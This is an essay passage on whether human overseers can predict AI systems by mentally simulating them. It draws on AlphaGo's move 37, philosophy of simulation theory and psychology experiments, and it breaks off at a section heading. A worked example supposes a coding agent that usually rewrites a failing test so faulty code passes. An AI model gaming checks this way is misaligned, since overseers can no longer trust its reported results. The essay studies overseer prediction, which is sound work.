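# Why human overseers may fail to mentally simulate non-humanlike AI policies

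## What it means to predict an agent by simulating it

People who supervise an AI system often need to predict what it will do. According to one account from philosophy and cognitive science, people predict what others will do by running their own motor and decision-making processes as if they were in the other person's situation. If that is right, supervisors should be good at predicting systems that act like people and bad at predicting systems that don't. In one well-documented case, experts at the board game Go failed to predict what a machine would do.

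In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program built by the London company Google DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles, and won four of them. Move 37 of the second game was a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing stone, where hardly anyone expected it. Michael Redmond, a professional of the top rank who was commentating in English, told the American Go E-Journal the next day that it "really took me by surprise", and that he was pretty sure it had surprised Lee too. In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis (2026), recalls that professional commentators at first took the move for a mistake, and that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo. Hassabis calls the move decisive, but by Redmond's account the game stayed roughly in balance into its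 middle stage, and AlphaGo drew ahead after Lee played a few slack moves.

After the match, Google put the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000. This estimate was possible because AlphaGo contained a model of human play. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how a neural network was trained on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict the move a strong human would make. On positions held back from training, the network predicted the expert's move 57.0% of the time, so a wrong first guess about a Go player is common. Move 37 was much more unexpected than an ordinary wrong guess. A typical position offers about 250 legal moves, so someone choosing at random would play any given move about forty times as often as 1 in 10,000.

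AlphaGo could play such a move because it also searched ahead. In the version Silver and colleagues published, each pass of the search that reaches a position s follows the move a with the highest Q(s, a) + u(s, a), where u(s, a) is proportional to P(s, a) / (1 + N(s, a)). P is the move's probability according to the model of human play, N counts how often the search has already tried the move, and Q is the average evaluation of the positions it has led to. A move with a tiny P starts with almost no bonus u, and the search may never reach it. If the search does reach it and the positions beyond look good, a high Q alone can make the search keep returning to it, and the program plays the move it has visited most. This fits what Redmond had heard, which was that one of the programmers found that the move lay on the edge of the search and the analysis of variations promoted it. Chris Maddison,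 one of the researchers, told the University of Toronto in *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match* that the search starts from human-like preferences but can "overwhelm that bias" when it finds something better.

### Policies, overseers and the need to predict

A *policy* is the learned or programmed rule a system uses to pick an action in each situation. Silver and colleagues write it p(a|s), the probability of action a in situation s. In AlphaGo, DeepMind calls the component that proposes moves the "policy network", and its summary page, Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, says this network selects the next move. But the policy that Lee faced was the whole procedure, including search, which was less human-like than the component designed to imitate experts.

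A *non-humanlike policy* is one that often picks actions a competent human in the same situation would rarely pick. One improbable action proves little about the kind of agent behind it, because humans sometimes choose such actions too. Google gave the same odds, 1 in 10,000, to Lee's own move 78, which turned the fourth game in his favor. AlphaGo's play was also not always strange. Redmond saw strong play but nothing he would call original in its first game, and he had expected its move 102, which seemed to catch Lee off guard. Lee could have anticipated that move by imagining what a top human would play, but Redmond guessed that he had underestimated the program and "wasn't treating it like a top human player".

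An *overseer* is a person who watches, approves, grades or can stop what an AI system does. Examples include a programmer who uses a coding agent (a program that writes and runs code by itself) and a contractor who scores a chatbot's answers. In a workshop proposal titled *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027) describe how a wrong expectation can hurt an overseer. Programmers keep a list, called .gitignore, of files that their version-control software should ignore. A user who wrongly believes that a coding agent cannot read those files may end up sending sensitive data to an outside company.

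Predicting an action means saying beforehand what the system will do, while judging a result means saying afterwards whether what it did was good. Between the two is a period when the action is visible but its results are not. The commentators were in this position just after move 37. Their verdict on the move included a prediction of how AlphaGo would use the stone over the next hundred moves, and that prediction was wrong.

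An overseer who judges only results can repair damage, compensate for it or retrain the system, but cannot prevent harm such as private files leaving the computer. To prevent harm, the overseer must predict it early enough to leave time to notice the problem, decide and act. If a system acts faster than a person can react, the overseer has to predict even earlier, and set limits or withhold permission in advance. But the prediction can be coarse. The overseer doesn't need to know which file a coding agent will open next, only whether its next few steps are likely to include one worth stopping.

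### Simulation and prediction from learned knowledge

To *simulate* an agent is to predict what it will do by running one's own motor or decision-making processes as if in its place. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997), a chess player imagines having the opponent's beliefs and goals, uses their own decision-making to choose a move, and expects the opponent to make that move.

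*Prediction from learned knowledge* means predicting an agent from stored facts, observed regularities or a theory about it, without simulating it. For example, a chess player might remember that the opponent trades queens whenever ahead.

The two methods differ in process but may give the same answer, since both chess players could arrive at the same move. It is often unclear which method someone has used to make an everyday prediction about an AI system. *Trilemma* (2026) studies how AI agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing the task. It defends its use of human vocabulary on practical grounds, arguing that someone who attributes a goal to an agent from the first half of a run can forecast the second half far better than someone who does not. A person could make that forecast by asking what they would do with such a goal, or by knowing what agents with such goals tend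 to do.

Move 37 is not enough to determine whether the commentators predicted moves by simulation or from patterns they had learned in human games. A simulation can only draw on the observer's *own repertoire*, the movements, strategies and ways of deciding that the observer can produce, and the shoulder hit lay outside the usual repertoire of a Go professional. But AlphaGo's model of human play, which had learned regularities from millions of recorded positions without simulating a player, also gave the move a very low probability. Commentators who relied only on learned patterns would have been just as surprised as those who asked themselves where they would play. Distinguishing the two methods requires cases where what a person can do differs from what that person has seen.

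### The argument in four steps

The argument that human overseers will fail to foresee non-humanlike policies runs as follows.

1. Overseers predict AI systems by simulation.
2. Simulation is accurate only as far as the agent resembles the overseer.
3. Some AI policies differ from human ones where it matters.
4. Nothing else available to overseers closes the gap.

If all four steps hold, overseers will miss some of the actions they most need to predict, but the argument fails if any step does. The two main rival views challenge different steps. On one view, people predict others from learned knowledge, so overseers don't depend on simulation at all. On the other, overseers may still rely on simulation, but the policies don't differ from humans in the ways that matter, at least for today's AI assistants, because a language model learns to imitate human characters from its training text. Someone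 could also accept the first three steps and reject the last because tests, records or software could make the predictions instead.

Even if the argument fails, its conclusion may still be true. Overseers who rely entirely on learned knowledge, nearly all of it from dealing with people, may be just as badly surprised. But the remedy in their case would be more experience of the system, whether or not they could ever act as it does.

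Parts of the argument have been around for some time. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) made the point about resemblance in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, arguing that consulting one's own brain works well enough for predicting other humans, who were the only powerful intelligences our ancestors had to predict. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) offers milder support for the claim that people rely on simulation. It describes human cognition as self-projective, which makes one's own mental life a particularly accessible reference point for interpreting other things. The argument needs more than this, since people may start from themselves and then correct. *Empathic Inference*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, says flatly that an AI will not have human-like motivations unless someone explicitly programs them in. That claim seems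 odd now that language models pick up human patterns from human writing without anyone programming them in one by one.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *An anthropomorphic AI dilemma* (2023) is probably the closest published version of the whole argument. Benson-Tilsen argues that people understand each other largely by finding, in their own minds, a twin of whatever is in the other person's. A coffee cup means much the same to two people, so each can make sense of what the other does with one. The twin is useful only if the two minds are also similar in related ways, because a goal or concept gets its implications from the rest of the mind it belongs to. If an AI system's abilities come from sources that humans do not share, humans have no such twin. They are left with black-box familiarity, which consists of knowledge of the system's past behaviour and some shallow generalisations from it. Benson-Tilsen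 expects these to fail once the system applies its abilities in a qualitatively new setting.

This argument rests on reflection rather than experiments, and it allows for exceptions. Black-box familiarity with a system can be enough if the setting doesn't change. Understanding can also hold up where constraints such as law, negotiation or proof shape behaviour regardless of what produces it. Benson-Tilsen allows that the whole line of reasoning might be wrong. The argument also concerns how a system works inside, whereas an overseer has to predict what it does. A system with thoroughly alien internals could still have a policy that picks what a person would pick, and simulation would give the right answers for as long as it did. Much of the disagreement over AI assistants is about how long that would last.

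### Three ways of being unlike a human

"Non-humanlike" can mean different things. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns against sorting minds into those that are basically human inside and those that are stereotypically mechanical. Lee seems to have moved AlphaGo from the second group to the first. Google DeepMind quotes him as saying that he thought the program was "merely a machine" until he saw "this move", and then decided that it was creative. Asking in what respect a system differs from a person is more useful for predicting what it will do.

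An AI policy may differ from a human in its **movement**. A robot arm can turn its wrist through a full circle, or reach a cup along a path that a human shoulder doesn't allow. AlphaGo's match in Seoul involved no such movement, because Aja Huang, a member of DeepMind's team, placed its stones by hand. An observer could have simulated Huang's reach perfectly and still have had no idea why the stone was going there. Experiments on watching and anticipating bodily actions apply fairly directly to robots, but they apply to a coding agent only if foreseeing a choice works like foreseeing a movement.

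A policy may differ from human ones in **strategy or choice**, as with move 37. Sometimes the cause is an unfamiliar aim. AlphaGo maximised its probability of winning and ignored the margin, so it would choose a near-certain win by a point and a half over a likely win by twenty. Late in the second game it played a move that commentators called a blatant mistake, and one professional later suggested that such slack-looking moves might be better understood as declarations of victory. Anyone who knows AlphaGo's aim can expect moves like this when it is ahead, without ever feeling the urge to play one. These differences can also shrink as people adopt the program's moves. In 2017 the world number one, Ke Jie, began a game against AlphaGo with an early corner move that was rare among human players and, according to DeepMind's *AlphaGo's next move*, a favourite of the program. Baker and Fan (2017)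 report in *Innovations of AlphaGo* that players of all levels had begun trying new moves and strategies because of it. A policy outside the human repertoire may therefore partly enter it over time, at least for people who have studied that policy.

Finally, an AI policy may differ from a person in **which tasks are easy and which are hard**. Human abilities tend to go together in familiar ways, so a person who can beat Lee Sedol at Go can be trusted to do many simpler things. AlphaGo, as Maddison remarked in 2016, "can't even tie its shoelaces". An overseer who expects an AI's abilities to follow the human pattern will misjudge which tasks it can do, and may leave it unsupervised on a task it fails because the task looks simple.

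## The case that people predict others by using their own repertoire

The claim that people predict each other by simulation comes from the philosophy of mind. In 1986, Robert Gordon and Jane Heal independently published papers against the standard view at the time, called the "theory theory". On that view, people predict each other using rules that they know but can't state, much as they know the grammar of their language. One such rule might be that people usually do what they believe will get them what they want.

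*Replication and Functionalism* (Heal 2003, a reprint of the 1986 paper) contrasts two accounts of how people predict others. In the first, the observer treats other people as complex objects and has to guess at their insides from outside, which Heal compares to the way "we view stars, clouds or geological formations". Heal thinks it much more plausible that people use a "replicative" strategy, reproducing the other person's thinking in their own minds.

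Gordon began with how people predict their own behavior. In an example quoted in *The Mental Simulation Debate* (Davies, 1994), someone imagines hearing footsteps from the basement and asks, "what shall I do now?" Only the sound is made up. The person actually believes that an intruder is the most likely cause and would find one awful, and they use their ordinary way of making decisions to reach an answer. To predict someone else, who may be braver or own a dog, the person also "tries to make adjustments for relevant differences", in Gordon's words.

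The main argument for simulation theory was efficiency. In *Rethinking the Simulation Theory*, Gordon (2025) asks why a brain would build and store a general theory of systems like itself when it could use itself as a stand-in for them. Everyone already has the machinery for making decisions, and reusing it takes few extra resources. This gives a reason to expect simulation but doesn't show that it happens, since people also learn a great deal about each other over a lifetime. The efficiency argument also depends on the other system being like the brain that simulates it. A person who supervises an AI system can use their own decision-making as a stand-in just as easily, whether or not it resembles the system's.

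### Goldman's procedure

Alvin Goldman set out the theory most fully in *Simulating Minds* (2006). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the procedure with Frank, who is standing outside a café, wants a beer and believes the café sells it. An observer who is elsewhere and not thirsty can predict what Frank will do as follows.

1. The observer takes on pretend versions of Frank's states, imagining wanting a beer and believing that this café sells it.
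2. The observer feeds these into their own decision-making, which runs *offline*. It works as it normally would, but its output doesn't set the body in motion. The output is a pretend decision to go in.
3. The observer recognises this output as a decision to go in and attributes it to Frank.

The observer never needs to know how decisions are made. In a passage that Davies quotes, Goldman (1989) set out two conditions under which such a simulation will be accurate. The process that drives the simulation must be the same as the one that drives the other person, or relevantly similar, and the two processes must start from the same or relevantly similar states.

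These conditions came out of a dispute with Daniel Dennett, who argued in 1987 that simulation is really a form of theorizing. Dennett wrote that if he pretends to be a suspension bridge and wonders what he will do when the wind blows, what comes to mind depends on his knowledge of physics. He saw no reason why pretending to have someone's beliefs should be different. Goldman and Heal agreed that simulating something radically different from oneself, such as a bridge, requires a theory. But they argued that simulating something similar doesn't, because the observer can run a similar process and see what it produces.

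That concession matters for overseers because it means the founders of the theory already accepted that simulation without knowledge fails for targets unlike the observer. The two conditions also show that simulation can fail in different ways. A Go player who learns that AlphaGo's only aim is to win, regardless of the margin, can correct the starting states by pretending to have that aim when using their own judgement. But the player cannot pretend to run AlphaGo's search through huge numbers of positions, and pretend beliefs cannot make up for a different process.

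Simulation also gives the observer no sign that the other system's process is different from their own. The philosopher Frank Jackson objected that an observer who simulates must be assuming that people are psychologically alike, which is itself a piece of theory. Simulation theorists can reply that simulation works because people are alike, whether or not anyone believes that they are, just as a pinch of salt, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's analogy, doesn't need to know chemistry to dissolve in water. This is a good defence of the theory, but it also means that an observer can simulate a very different system and still get a definite, natural-seeming answer.

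### How one's own states leak in

Even two people seldom start from exactly the same mental states. To predict how an acquaintance will vote, an observer who finds one candidate obviously better has to set that preference aside and imagine deciding with the acquaintance's preferences. Goldman calls this "quarantine". It takes effort because the observer's own beliefs and desires keep intruding on the simulation, and when it fails, the observer attributes them to the other person. A standard example is the curse of knowledge, the tendency to assume that other people know what one knows.

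People make this kind of mistake even about themselves. People who have been given a coffee mug typically ask for more money to part with it than people without one would give up to get it. But people who predict their own asking price beforehand guess too low. *Simulation Theory*, an entry on Encyclopedia.com, recounts how Shaun Nichols, Stephen Stich and Alan Leslie used this result against simulation in 1995. They argued that the predictor and the later owner have the same decision-making system, and that the situation is so simple that nobody should feed in the wrong inputs. In reply, the entry cites research by George Loewenstein and others in which people's current state limited what they could imagine, so that someone who doesn't own a mug has trouble pretending to be attached to it.

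The reply is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute. If any wrong prediction can be attributed to leakage, errors can't be used as evidence for or against simulation. Saxe (2005), in *Against simulation*, uses people's errors to argue against the theory. Researchers can test for leakage if they know what the observer would have chosen, because leakage should bias the observer's errors toward that choice.

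Gordon has since moved further from Goldman and rejects the idea that observers look inward, classify a state of their own and then transfer it to someone else. In *Rethinking the Simulation Theory*, Gordon argues that the planning system starts with a single set of facts that it applies to everyone. If there is a puddle in the path, the observer expects other people to step around it, without thinking about what they believe. When a man absorbed in his phone walks straight into it, the observer leaves the puddle out of the prediction for that man alone. Gordon compares this to video compression, in which each frame starts as a copy of the previous one and only the differences need storing.

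On this version, overseers start by treating the system as though it knew what they know and cared about what they care about, and they correct this only after it surprises them. Gordon thinks this strategy worked well in the small, uniform groups in which humans lived for most of their history, but that it needs extensive corrections for people from distant cultures. It could need even more for an AI system. If the system behaved like a person nearly all the time, its overseer would also have few surprises to learn from before an important one.

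According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the consensus is that people both simulate others and theorise about them, though nobody has established how much each contributes. Heal limits simulation to steps of thought that make sense given their content. If you want sushi and believe you can order it by calling a certain restaurant, I can work out by simulation that you'll call. But to predict how a drug will affect your thinking, I need to know what the drug does. By the same reasoning, an overseer could follow a system's plan by simulation, but would need separate knowledge to predict that a stray space in the question would change its answer.

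Some of the best evidence that people use their own mental processes to understand others concerns emotions. Goldman and Chandra Sripada reviewed cases of patients with brain damage who had lost much of their ability to feel fear, disgust or anger, and who also had trouble recognising that same emotion in other people's faces. These patients still understood what the emotion was, so they should have been able to recognise it if knowledge alone were enough. People with Huntington's disease, which can impair the experience of disgust, show a similar pattern with faces, but they can still recognise disgust from other visual cues. So even for emotions, simulation seems to be one of several methods people use. Recognising disgust in a face is also very different from predicting what a coding agent will do with a file.

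### The motor version

A second line of research applies the idea to bodily movement. The psychologist Wolfgang Prinz proposed that the brain represents the actions it perceives and plans in a common format, an idea known as *common coding*. Seeing someone reach for a cup would then activate some of the same representations as planning to reach for it. This process is automatic and mostly unconscious, whereas in Goldman's procedure the observer deliberately imagines Frank's thirst.

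Around 1990, Giacomo Rizzolatti's team in Parma accidentally found support for this view. They were recording from single neurons in a region of the macaque brain that helps control goal-directed actions such as grasping. Between trials, while the monkey sat still and watched an experimenter set out objects, some of these neurons fired as though the monkey were grasping the objects itself. The team called them *mirror neurons*. Later studies found signs of a similar system in humans. Many philosophers and neuroscientists thought this system carried out simulation. Saxe summarizes the idea as a mechanism for "directly perceiving, or 'resonating' with, the contents of other minds".

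That first interpretation went beyond the recordings, which showed only that the neurons fire while an animal watches an action. Critics such as Gergely Csibra and Pierre Jacob suggested that mirroring comes after the observer has understood the action by other means. Jacob proposes that the observer first works out what the other person intends, and that mirroring then computes the next movement. This undermines mirror neurons as an explanation of how people grasp intentions. It does less damage to the claim that matters for overseers, that people predict others by using their own repertoire, because computing the next movement is a form of prediction.

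Explanations of how a system for moving one's own body could predict someone else's movements usually start from the *comparator model*, which describes how people control their own movements. *Predictive Mechanisms Are Not Involved the Same Way* (Sahaï, Pacherie and colleagues, 2017) lays out the model's steps, illustrated here with someone reaching for a cup.

1. The person represents the state they want, with the hand around the cup.
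2. The brain computes a motor command suited to the current position of the hand and the cup.
3. A copy of the command, the *efference copy*, goes to a *forward model*, which predicts the sensory results of the movement before they arrive.
4. The brain compares the predicted result with the wanted one. If the hand is going to miss, it can correct the command without waiting to see the miss.
5. Once the hand is moving, feedback from the eyes and muscles shows what is really happening. Comparing this with the wanted result corrects the command, and comparing it with the prediction improves the forward model for next time.

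An observer has no copy of another person's command, so the model must be adapted to explain how people predict movements they watch. In the version Sahaï and colleagues describe, the observer guesses the other person's goal from what is visible, works out the command that would serve this goal, and uses their own motor system to predict how the movement should look. If the real movement looks different, the observer revises the command and then the goal. Margaret Wilson and Günther Knoblich similarly argued in 2005 that the urge to imitate what we see feeds back into perception and generates expectations about how the action will continue. They limited this claim to watching members of one's own species.

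Some evidence comes from interfering directly with the motor system. In an experiment by Elsner and colleagues, which Sahaï and colleagues review, people watched moving dots that traced a hand reaching for an object. Viewers normally look at the object before the hand gets there. Magnetic stimulation over the part of the brain that controls the hand slowed these anticipatory glances, but stimulation over the leg area didn't. This would be hard to explain if the glances depended only on visual knowledge of how hands move. In an earlier experiment by the same group, viewers looked ahead only when the dots moved as a living body would. Simulation could explain that result, but learned knowledge could explain it equally well, because people have seen far more natural movement than unnatural movement.

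The motor system also seems to represent what a partner is supposed to do. Sebanz and colleagues showed people a hand wearing a red or green ring and had them press a button when they saw their assigned colour. The hand also pointed left or right, which was irrelevant to the task. The pointing made no difference to people working alone with one button. When a partner sat beside them and used a second button to respond to the other colour, people responded more slowly if the hand pointed towards the partner's button. People in charge of both buttons show the same pattern, which suggests that participants had represented their partner's response as well as their own.

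All of this evidence concerns people watching people. If the observer has to derive a motor command, prediction should fail at that step when the agent moves in a way for which no human command exists. Experiments on robots and on people born without arms have tested this. For an agent that writes code, the motor evidence supports the argument only by analogy, by showing that in at least one domain brains reuse the systems that produce action to make predictions.

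### Empathic inference

Yudkowsky argued the point about resemblance more fully in another 2008 essay, *Humans in Funny Suits*, on the website Read the Sequences. The title refers to science-fiction aliens who look strange but think like people. Yudkowsky explains them by what he calls *empathic inference*. He argues that a human brain is far too complicated to model piece by piece, so people can predict another person only by configuring their own brain to imitate the other person's, "synchronizing gears you don't understand".

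People know that others may be angry when they are calm, or may believe different things. But Yudkowsky argues that adjusting for these differences only changes the settings of a machine that both people have. You can imagine being angrier, but you can't rearrange your visual cortex to see as a creature from a world with four spatial dimensions would. If a mind had emotions that no human has ever felt, or had nothing like emotions, there would be no setting to choose. Yudkowsky also doubts that people can stop using their own way of thinking just by deciding to, because they don't experience it as one special case among many.

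The claim that people can predict others only by using their own repertoire is too strong, as one of Yudkowsky's own examples shows. Natural selection builds complex things without thinking or feeling, and biologists long misunderstood it by treating it as though it had purposes. They eventually learned to predict it well, even though nobody can empathise with it. Yudkowsky credits this to overwhelming experimental evidence and clear mathematics, and describes the process as long and difficult. A companion essay, *Sympathetic Minds*, also on Read the Sequences, says that empathy is not the only possible way to predict other minds. Yudkowsky has in mind an AI system that models humans without imitating them, but biologists did something comparable using human brains.

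Although working out the inner structure of an unfamiliar mind might take lifetimes of scientific work, an overseer can often make do with coarse predictions of what the system does. The overseer can make these by counting the system's past actions, if the same kind of situation comes up often enough.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how much an overseer can lose by simulating the wrong kind of agent. Suppose a coding agent writes a program that fails a test. It can fix the program (A), ask the programmer what to do (B), or rewrite the test so that the faulty program passes (C). In the same position, the overseer would choose A, B and C with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, while the agent chooses them with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7.

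An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that people usually expect a range of actions, some of which would surprise them more than others. So suppose the overseer forecasts the agent's actions using p, the probabilities that they would take each action themselves. Their best single guess is A, which would be right 70% of the time for someone just like them but is right 10% of the time for this agent.

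The guess ignores how confident the overseer was. To take this into account, measure the surprise of an action x as log2(1/p(x)), in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing heads. On this scale A would carry about half a bit and C about 3.3 bits. Move 37, at odds of 1 in 10,000, carried about 13.3. If the agent's true probabilities are q, the overseer's average extra surprise, compared with someone who knew q, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

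KL(system‖overseer) = Σ q(x) log2(q(x)/p(x))

= 0.1 × log2(1/7) + 0.2 × log2(1) + 0.7 × log2(7)

= 0.6 × log2(7) ≈ 1.68 bits per action.

Action B adds nothing to the total, because the overseer and the agent choose it equally often. If the overseer thought C was impossible, p(C) would be 0 and the total would be infinite.

Partial knowledge of the agent quickly reduces the overseer's prediction error. For example, an overseer who has seen records of the agent's past choices might blend the agent's true probabilities with their own.

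| Basis of the forecast | A | B | C | Best guess is right | Extra surprise (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own choices only | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 10% | 1.68 |
| Three parts own choices, one part the agent's | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 10% | 0.79 |
| Equal parts | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 40% (A and C tie) | 0.37 |
| No idea, equal odds for each action | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 33% (all tie) | 0.43 |

Giving the agent's true probabilities a weight of one quarter more than halves the extra surprise, but the overseer's best guess is still A, which is wrong nine times out of ten. Whether this matters depends on how the overseer uses the forecast. If the overseer pauses the agent whenever rewriting the test seems more than 20% likely, a weight of one quarter is enough to trigger the pause, because it raises the predicted probability of C from 0.10 to 0.25.

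The last row of the table is the hardest case for simulation. The agent is so different from the overseer that an overseer who asked "What would I do?" would be more surprised, and guess right less often, than one who admitted to having no idea. A mistaken theory can be even worse than simulation. An overseer convinced that the agent nearly always asks for help, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05, would have a surprise of about 2.33 bits.

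### Predictions that evidence can test

If people rely on simulation, they should predict an agent less accurately the less it resembles them. This prediction is the one that matters most for oversight. But people who rely on learned knowledge would also predict less accurately when a dissimilar agent is also unfamiliar, so a good test has to vary the agent's similarity while keeping its familiarity the same.

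If people predict others by simulation, their mistakes should also be **biased towards what they would do themselves**. In the example, the overseer wrongly expects the agent to fix the program. A more cautious overseer, who would have asked for help, should wrongly expect it to ask. If both overseers relied instead on the same general knowledge of how programmers behave, they would both expect the agent to do what most programmers do, regardless of their own habits. Researchers can therefore distinguish the two explanations by studying people whose own choices are unusual.

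Finally, people should **get better at predicting a task by practising it themselves**, beyond what they gain by watching it. This prediction best distinguishes the two views, because practice adds to a person's own repertoire while watching adds mainly to what they know. One study compared basketball players with coaches and sports journalists who had watched just as much basketball. Practice would help overseers only if it included the system's way of doing the task. A programmer who spends another year fixing programs honestly is no better at predicting that an agent will rewrite the tests, and may become more confident that it won't.

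## The case that people predict others from learned knowledge

A programmer might learn to expect an agent to rewrite failing tests just by reading records of its past work, without feeling tempted to do the same. According to the theory theory, which Gordon and Heal argued against in 1986, people normally predict each other this way, using what they know about people much as they use what they know about objects to predict that a dropped glass will break.

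Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist and one of the view's main defenders, compares children to scientists. In her account, children watch what people do, form ideas about what makes them do it, and revise those ideas when someone surprises them. The order in which children's skills appear gives this view some support. Saxe points out that two-year-olds can reason correctly about a person whose desires differ from theirs, but need at least another year to understand that a person can have different beliefs. Two-year-olds have both beliefs and desires, so if they predicted others just by simulating them with their own minds, it's not obvious why one skill should come so much later. Simulation theorists can answer that pretending to believe something false is harder than pretending to want something, so this evidence doesn't settle much.

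Stich and Nichols (1995), in *Second Thoughts on Simulation*, use "theory" for any stored body of information about how minds work and lead to behaviour. This information could consist of rules of thumb or typical cases, and might be more like knowledge of cooking or good manners than like physics. In this sense, an overseer's memory that an agent once deleted a failing test is part of the overseer's theory of that agent.

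Even with such a broad definition, the two views make different predictions. If people rely on stored information, gaps and mistakes in that information will make their predictions wrong. If they simulate, ignorance of psychology should do no harm, because their own minds have the same quirks as the minds they are predicting. Stich and Nichols accept that people often use something like simulation to work out what someone else believes. To guess who a colleague thinks was the third president of the United States, for example, people probably recall the answer themselves and assume that the colleague believes the same. But Stich and Nichols doubt that people predict behaviour this way.

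### Predicting a chess program

Dennett argued that simulation is a form of theorizing. He also described three ways of predicting a system, which he called *stances*, using a chess-playing computer as his standard example.

Someone taking the *physical stance* would predict the computer's next move from the state of its circuits and the laws of physics, which would work in principle but take far too long. Someone taking the *design stance* would ask what the program was built to do and assume that it works as intended. For example, a player who knows that a program looks only six moves ahead can set a trap that closes on the seventh. Someone taking the *intentional stance* would treat the program as an agent that knows the rules and wants to win, and would expect it to make the best move available.

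Human players can take the intentional stance toward a chess program without knowing how it works or working the same way themselves. But they still have to find the best move, and a simulation theorist can say that they do this with their own chess thinking. Gordon pointed out in 1986 that chess players report picturing the board from the other side even when their opponent is a computer. The two accounts lead to different predictions when players have bad habits. A player who tends to attack too early would expect an early attack from their opponent if they were simulating, but would expect something sounder if they were asking what a rational player would do and knew that early attacks are a mistake.

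An observer who takes the intentional stance toward a much stronger program can expect it to win but can't find its best move. The design stance sometimes allows a more detailed prediction. For example, AlphaGo's slack late moves were less surprising to people who knew that its design took no account of the winning margin. But an overseer usually knows less about the design of a modern AI system than this example suggests, because the system learned its policy in training instead of following one that a programmer wrote.

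### The argument from error

Stich and Nichols argued in 1992 that people's mistakes about each other are evidence against simulation. Saxe illustrates this with a water slide that curves before it ends above a pool. Someone could predict where an inner tube would land by sending a miniature one down a scale model, and their errors would scatter evenly around the right answer. Many people who answer without a model draw the tube continuing to curve through the air, so their errors all go the same way. Saxe concludes that they are using a mistaken theory of motion, and argues that people's errors about minds are one-sided in the same way.

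Some of the original evidence has become doubtful, including an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer on people who had bought tickets in an office lottery. Those who had picked their own ticket asked for $8.67 on average to sell it back, while those who had been assigned a ticket asked for $1.96. Stich found that students almost never predicted this gap. But Anton Kühberger and colleagues failed to reproduce the gap in four experiments. Nichols, Stich and Leslie (1995), in *Choice Effects and the Ineffectiveness of Simulation*, replied that it had appeared in their own version, and that observers who watched the procedure on videotape had not predicted it. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) raise another problem with such research. Some people may wrongly believe that one of several identical tickets is more likely to win, and choosing lets them have the one they already preferred.

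An experiment on married couples supports the argument better. Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich asked husbands and wives separately how often they were responsible for common good and bad events in their marriage. Each then predicted how their spouse would answer. People claimed about as much responsibility for bad events as for good ones, but they predicted that their spouse would claim more of the credit and less of the blame. Students who didn't know the couples expected an even stronger bias. When asked to explain their predictions, 83% of these students cited self-serving motives for at least one kind of event.

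If people had predicted their spouses' answers by simulation, they should have expected fairly even-handed ones, because they had just given such answers themselves. Instead, they wrongly predicted answers that were less like their own and more in line with the common belief that everyone wants to look good.

### Wrong inputs

Simulation theorists usually reply that the observer's machinery works properly but starts from the wrong inputs. Saxe accepts this reply for the curse of knowledge, where people fail to set aside something they know. It is also plausible for Stanley Milgram's 1963 experiment, in which an experimenter ordered people to give a student what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. Twenty-six of the 40 participants continued to the strongest shock. When Milgram described the experiment to 14 psychology students at Yale, none of them predicted that more than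 3 people in 100 would.

Short and Riggs (2016), in *Defending simulation theory against the argument from error*, argue that the students didn't feel the pressure that makes people obey, because no authority figure was giving them orders, so their simulations left it out. But in an experiment that Stich and Nichols cite, Günter Bierbrauer had people watch a word-for-word re-enactment of one participant obeying to the end, and some of them played the participant's part. They still greatly underestimated how many others would obey.

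A simulation theorist could answer that acting a part isn't the same as being under real pressure. Stich and Nichols object that pretend inputs always differ from real ones, so simulation theorists can always give this answer unless they say in advance which differences matter. Stich and Nichols also ask why everyday predictions are usually right if small differences can spoil a simulation. The mug experiment raises the same problem, because people in it were predicting their own behaviour. In one group that Nichols and colleagues describe, people guessed they would trade the mug for $3.73 on average, but asked for $5.40 once they had it.

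The reply is weaker for the married couples. Short and Riggs suggest that people claim so much responsibility because they remember their own actions best, and that their spouses fail to simulate this effect. But they admit that a difference in emotional state is harder to find here, and everyone making a prediction had just answered the same questions about the same marriage.

In an experiment by Ted Ruffman, a child and another observer saw a dish of red and green beads and a dish of yellow ones. Someone then moved a bead from the first dish into a bag under cover. The child knew that this bead was green, but the observer didn't. When asked what colour the observer thought it was, most four-year-olds said red. Children who attributed their own knowledge to the observer would have said green. Guessing would have led some to say yellow, but none did. Saxe thinks they were applying a false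 rule, that someone who doesn't know something must be wrong about it. Short and Riggs suggest instead that the child has to suppress the fact that the bead is green to imagine the observer's view. This also stops the child from answering "green", so only "red" is left. The result fits both explanations.

Other mistakes favour simulation. When Lee Ross and colleagues asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a large sign that read "Repent", those who agreed thought 60% of other students would agree, while those who refused thought only 27% would. Short and Riggs see this bias towards one's own choice as just what simulation theory predicts, although someone could also get this result by applying a rule that other people are like oneself.

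The argument from error therefore shows that beliefs about how minds work enter into many predictions, but it does not show that people never simulate. In 2003, Nichols and Stich softened their earlier position and proposed that simulation probably accounts for the kinds of prediction that people usually get right, such as what conclusion someone will draw from given facts. Saxe disagrees, because a rule of thumb can also be right most of the time. But Saxe accepts that the mirror system may help represent simple actions and some basic emotions, so the dispute is mainly about thoughts and choices.

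### Working back from actions to goals

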